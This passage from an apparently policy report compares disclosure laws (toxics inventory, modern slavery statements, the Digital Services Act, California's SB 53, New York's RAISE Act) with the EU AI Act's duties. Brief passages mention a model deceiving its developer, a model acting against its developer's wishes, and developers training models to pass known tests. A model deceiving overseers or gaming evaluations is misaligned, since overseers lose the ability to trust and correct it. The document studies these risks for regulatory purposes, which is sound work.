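Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which supplied the emissions data for King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care. Reported releases fell substantially in the first decade, and people often cite the inventory as a success for transparency.

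This is difficult to prove. The duty began nationwide at once and no comparable earlier figures exist, so there is no good comparison group. Other environmental laws also became stricter during those years.

The figures are also open to doubt. A plant may calculate or estimate its releases instead of measuring them, as the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains. For example, it can subtract the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. A plant can therefore report a large fall in releases by changing how it calculates them.

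Government monitors near the plants, a partial check on the reports, didn't always show falls as large as the plants reported. Researchers have also tested the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Many large collections of real measurements fit this pattern, while the first digits of invented numbers tend to be spread more evenly. Reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit, though a later test of the inventory found no sign of widespread manipulation. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures had become more accurate over time.

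Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. The government's data showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a ProPublica reporter investigated and found that it didn't exist.

According to its *TRI Data Quality*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for suspicious reports by checking for plants whose figures have changed sharply, plants that have entered the same quantities for more than two years, and plants that gave different numbers to other EPA programmes. The AI Office could make similar checks with little effort. For instance, the Model Documentation Form covers both training compute and energy use, so the Office could ask a developer about a discrepancy between the two.

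### Statements on modern slavery

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires much less. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The topics listed in the Act are optional, and a company can even comply by stating that it has done nothing.

There is no fine for failing to publish. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but it didn't use this power in the Act's first years. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that more than a third of the companies covered weren't complying. It blamed the poor quality of many statements partly on the lack of penalties.

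Even a diligent reader will struggle to compare the statements, because one company may describe its training courses and another its contracts with suppliers. A company that searches thoroughly for forced labour and reports finding some may also appear worse than a competitor that never searched. AI developers' safety frameworks are also hard to compare, but the Code at least requires signatories to cover a fixed list of topics, and the law behind it provides for fines.

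### The Digital Services Act

The EU's law on online platforms is the closest comparison for enforcement, because the Commission also supervises the largest companies under it. Platforms must publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Whenever they remove or restrict a post, they must send an explanation to a public database. The largest platforms must also keep a searchable archive of advertisements and give researchers access to public data.

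Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, especially X's. The platforms had also used the database's categories differently, so a platform with more removals wasn't necessarily stricter. The Commission has since introduced a common template for the transparency reports, which should make them easier to compare.

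These findings describe the quality of the disclosures and don't show whether having to explain themselves led platforms to moderate content better. As with the AI Act, there was no exempt group of similar companies to compare them with.

The first fine came on 5 December 2025, two years after the Commission had opened proceedings. X had to pay €120 million because its advertisement archive was inadequate, it had obstructed researchers' access to data, and its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, was deceptive in the Commission's view. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its own archive, for example by showing advertisements in full and updating the information within 24 hours.

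The threat of a fine therefore changed at least one company's practice. Outsiders could check whether the company met this duty, since anyone can search an archive and see what is missing. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, its first fines are more likely to be for missing or incomplete training-data summaries than for poor risk assessments. The two years also suggest that a case opened in early 2027 might not end in a fine until 2029.

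### California and New York

California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks mentioned earlier, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days | The public |
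| Publish a report with each new model, including a summary of the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State authorities |
| Summarise the risks of using models inside the company | State authorities |

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a large developer. In the earlier example, a company could save €5 million by leaving out a document. If it faced a single $1 million fine, it would profit from the omission even if it were certain to be caught.

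Companies have nevertheless produced the documents. Anthropic, for instance, published a framework written for the Californian law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

An early dispute showed how a published promise can be used against a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

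Whoever was right, outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was public and the law required OpenAI to follow it. In Europe, the AI Office would have the full framework and the power to ask about it, but a watchdog group might have only a summary. The case also supports the worry about vague promises, because OpenAI's defence depended on an unclear sentence it had written itself.

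New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law after amendments the governor negotiated. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can have affected what developers did in 2026 only if they were preparing for it.

### What can be credited to the EU

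The largest American developers are subject to both the EU's rules and California's, but the details of what each law requires can sometimes show which one caused a change:

| What a developer does | EU requirement | Californian requirement | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its full safety framework | A summary, and only if necessary | Yes, with limited redactions | California |
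| Gives a regulator its unredacted framework and a detailed model report | Yes, if it has signed the Code | No | EU |
| Publishes a training-data summary on the EU template | Yes | A different, high-level summary under another law | EU |
| Reports serious incidents confidentially | Yes | Yes, with a different definition | Unclear |
| Puts a watermark in text | Yes | No | EU |

California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the Code does. Its definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It may not cover a break-in at another company that harms nobody. If a developer reported such a break-in to both authorities, the Code would explain the European report better than California's law would.

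California has a separate law on marks for images, audio and video, and legislators there had also chosen 2 August 2026 as its starting date, so the timing of a new mark doesn't help distinguish the EU's influence from California's. The California law doesn't cover text, so Anthropic's decision to watermark the text its models write is better evidence of the EU's influence than a new mark in an image generator would be.

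The EU's influence is easier to separate from California's among smaller developers. The hypothetical model from the beginning, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's. If a company whose largest model is that size writes a safety framework, SB 53 can't have required it. The company might still be copying its larger competitors, which wrote theirs partly to comply with SB 53.

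The EU and California laws may also work better together than either would alone. The AI Office can compare a company's confidential model report with what the company published under California's law, and ask about any difference. A false answer to a formal request could lead to a far larger fine than California can impose.

### Four conditions, and a way around them

The mining and carbon laws worked best. Both required companies to publish comparable figures in documents that investors already read. Inspectors or outside verifiers could check the figures the studies relied on. Neither law punished a company for honestly reporting a bad figure. The companies improved because they expected investors and others to react.

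The toxics inventory had comparable figures and many readers, but weak checks on accuracy. Modern slavery statements had no common measure, no routine checks and hardly any penalties, so even interested readers could do little with them.

The table below compares the AI Act's duties on four features: a common measure, a reader who can act on the information, a check on its accuracy, and a sanction. The maximum fine is almost the same for every duty, so the last column shows how easily the authorities could prove a breach.

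| Duty | Comparable measure | Reader able to act | Check on accuracy | Proving a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Partly: a common template, but wide size bands | Rights holders, if they can recognise their work | Weak: outsiders can't see the data | Easy if it is missing, harder if it is vague |
| Documentation for authorities | Yes for compute, size and energy | AI Office, if it asks | Further questions or tests | Easy if it is missing |
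| Information for downstream providers | Partly | Business customers, who can also complain | Customers notice some errors in use | Fairly easy with a customer's help |
| Copyright policy | No | Mainly the AI Office | Rights holders can watch the crawlers on their own sites | Moderate |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | No: each developer sets its own limits | AI Office | Outside evaluators and the Commission's own tests | Hard |
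| Cybersecurity | No | AI Office | Inspection, or a successful attack | Hard before an attack |
| Serious-incident reports | Partly: fixed categories, but unclear thresholds | AI Office | Victims, researchers and whistleblowers | Hard if nobody else noticed |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Yes for whether a mark exists | Anyone with the right detector | Anyone can generate a test file | Easy if there is no mark |
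| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Users | Any user | Easy |

Marks and chatbot notices meet the conditions best, and the duties on systemic risk meet them worst, although the possible harm is much greater. The duties on systemic risk can still be useful because they also require developers to act, but readers can't be relied on to put developers under the kind of pressure that worked on mine owners.

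The heart surgery case is a reason not to rely on the four conditions alone. Death rates could be compared, patients and doctors could act on them, and the states adjusted them with clinical data. Sick patients still suffered, because surgeons found it easier to improve their figures by avoiding them than by operating better. The carbon laws had a similar weakness, since a company could move its emissions to a supplier or an exempt plant.

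The AI Office could create a comparable measure of risk by running the same tests on every leading model. It would have to keep the tests secret and change them often to stop developers from training their models to pass them.
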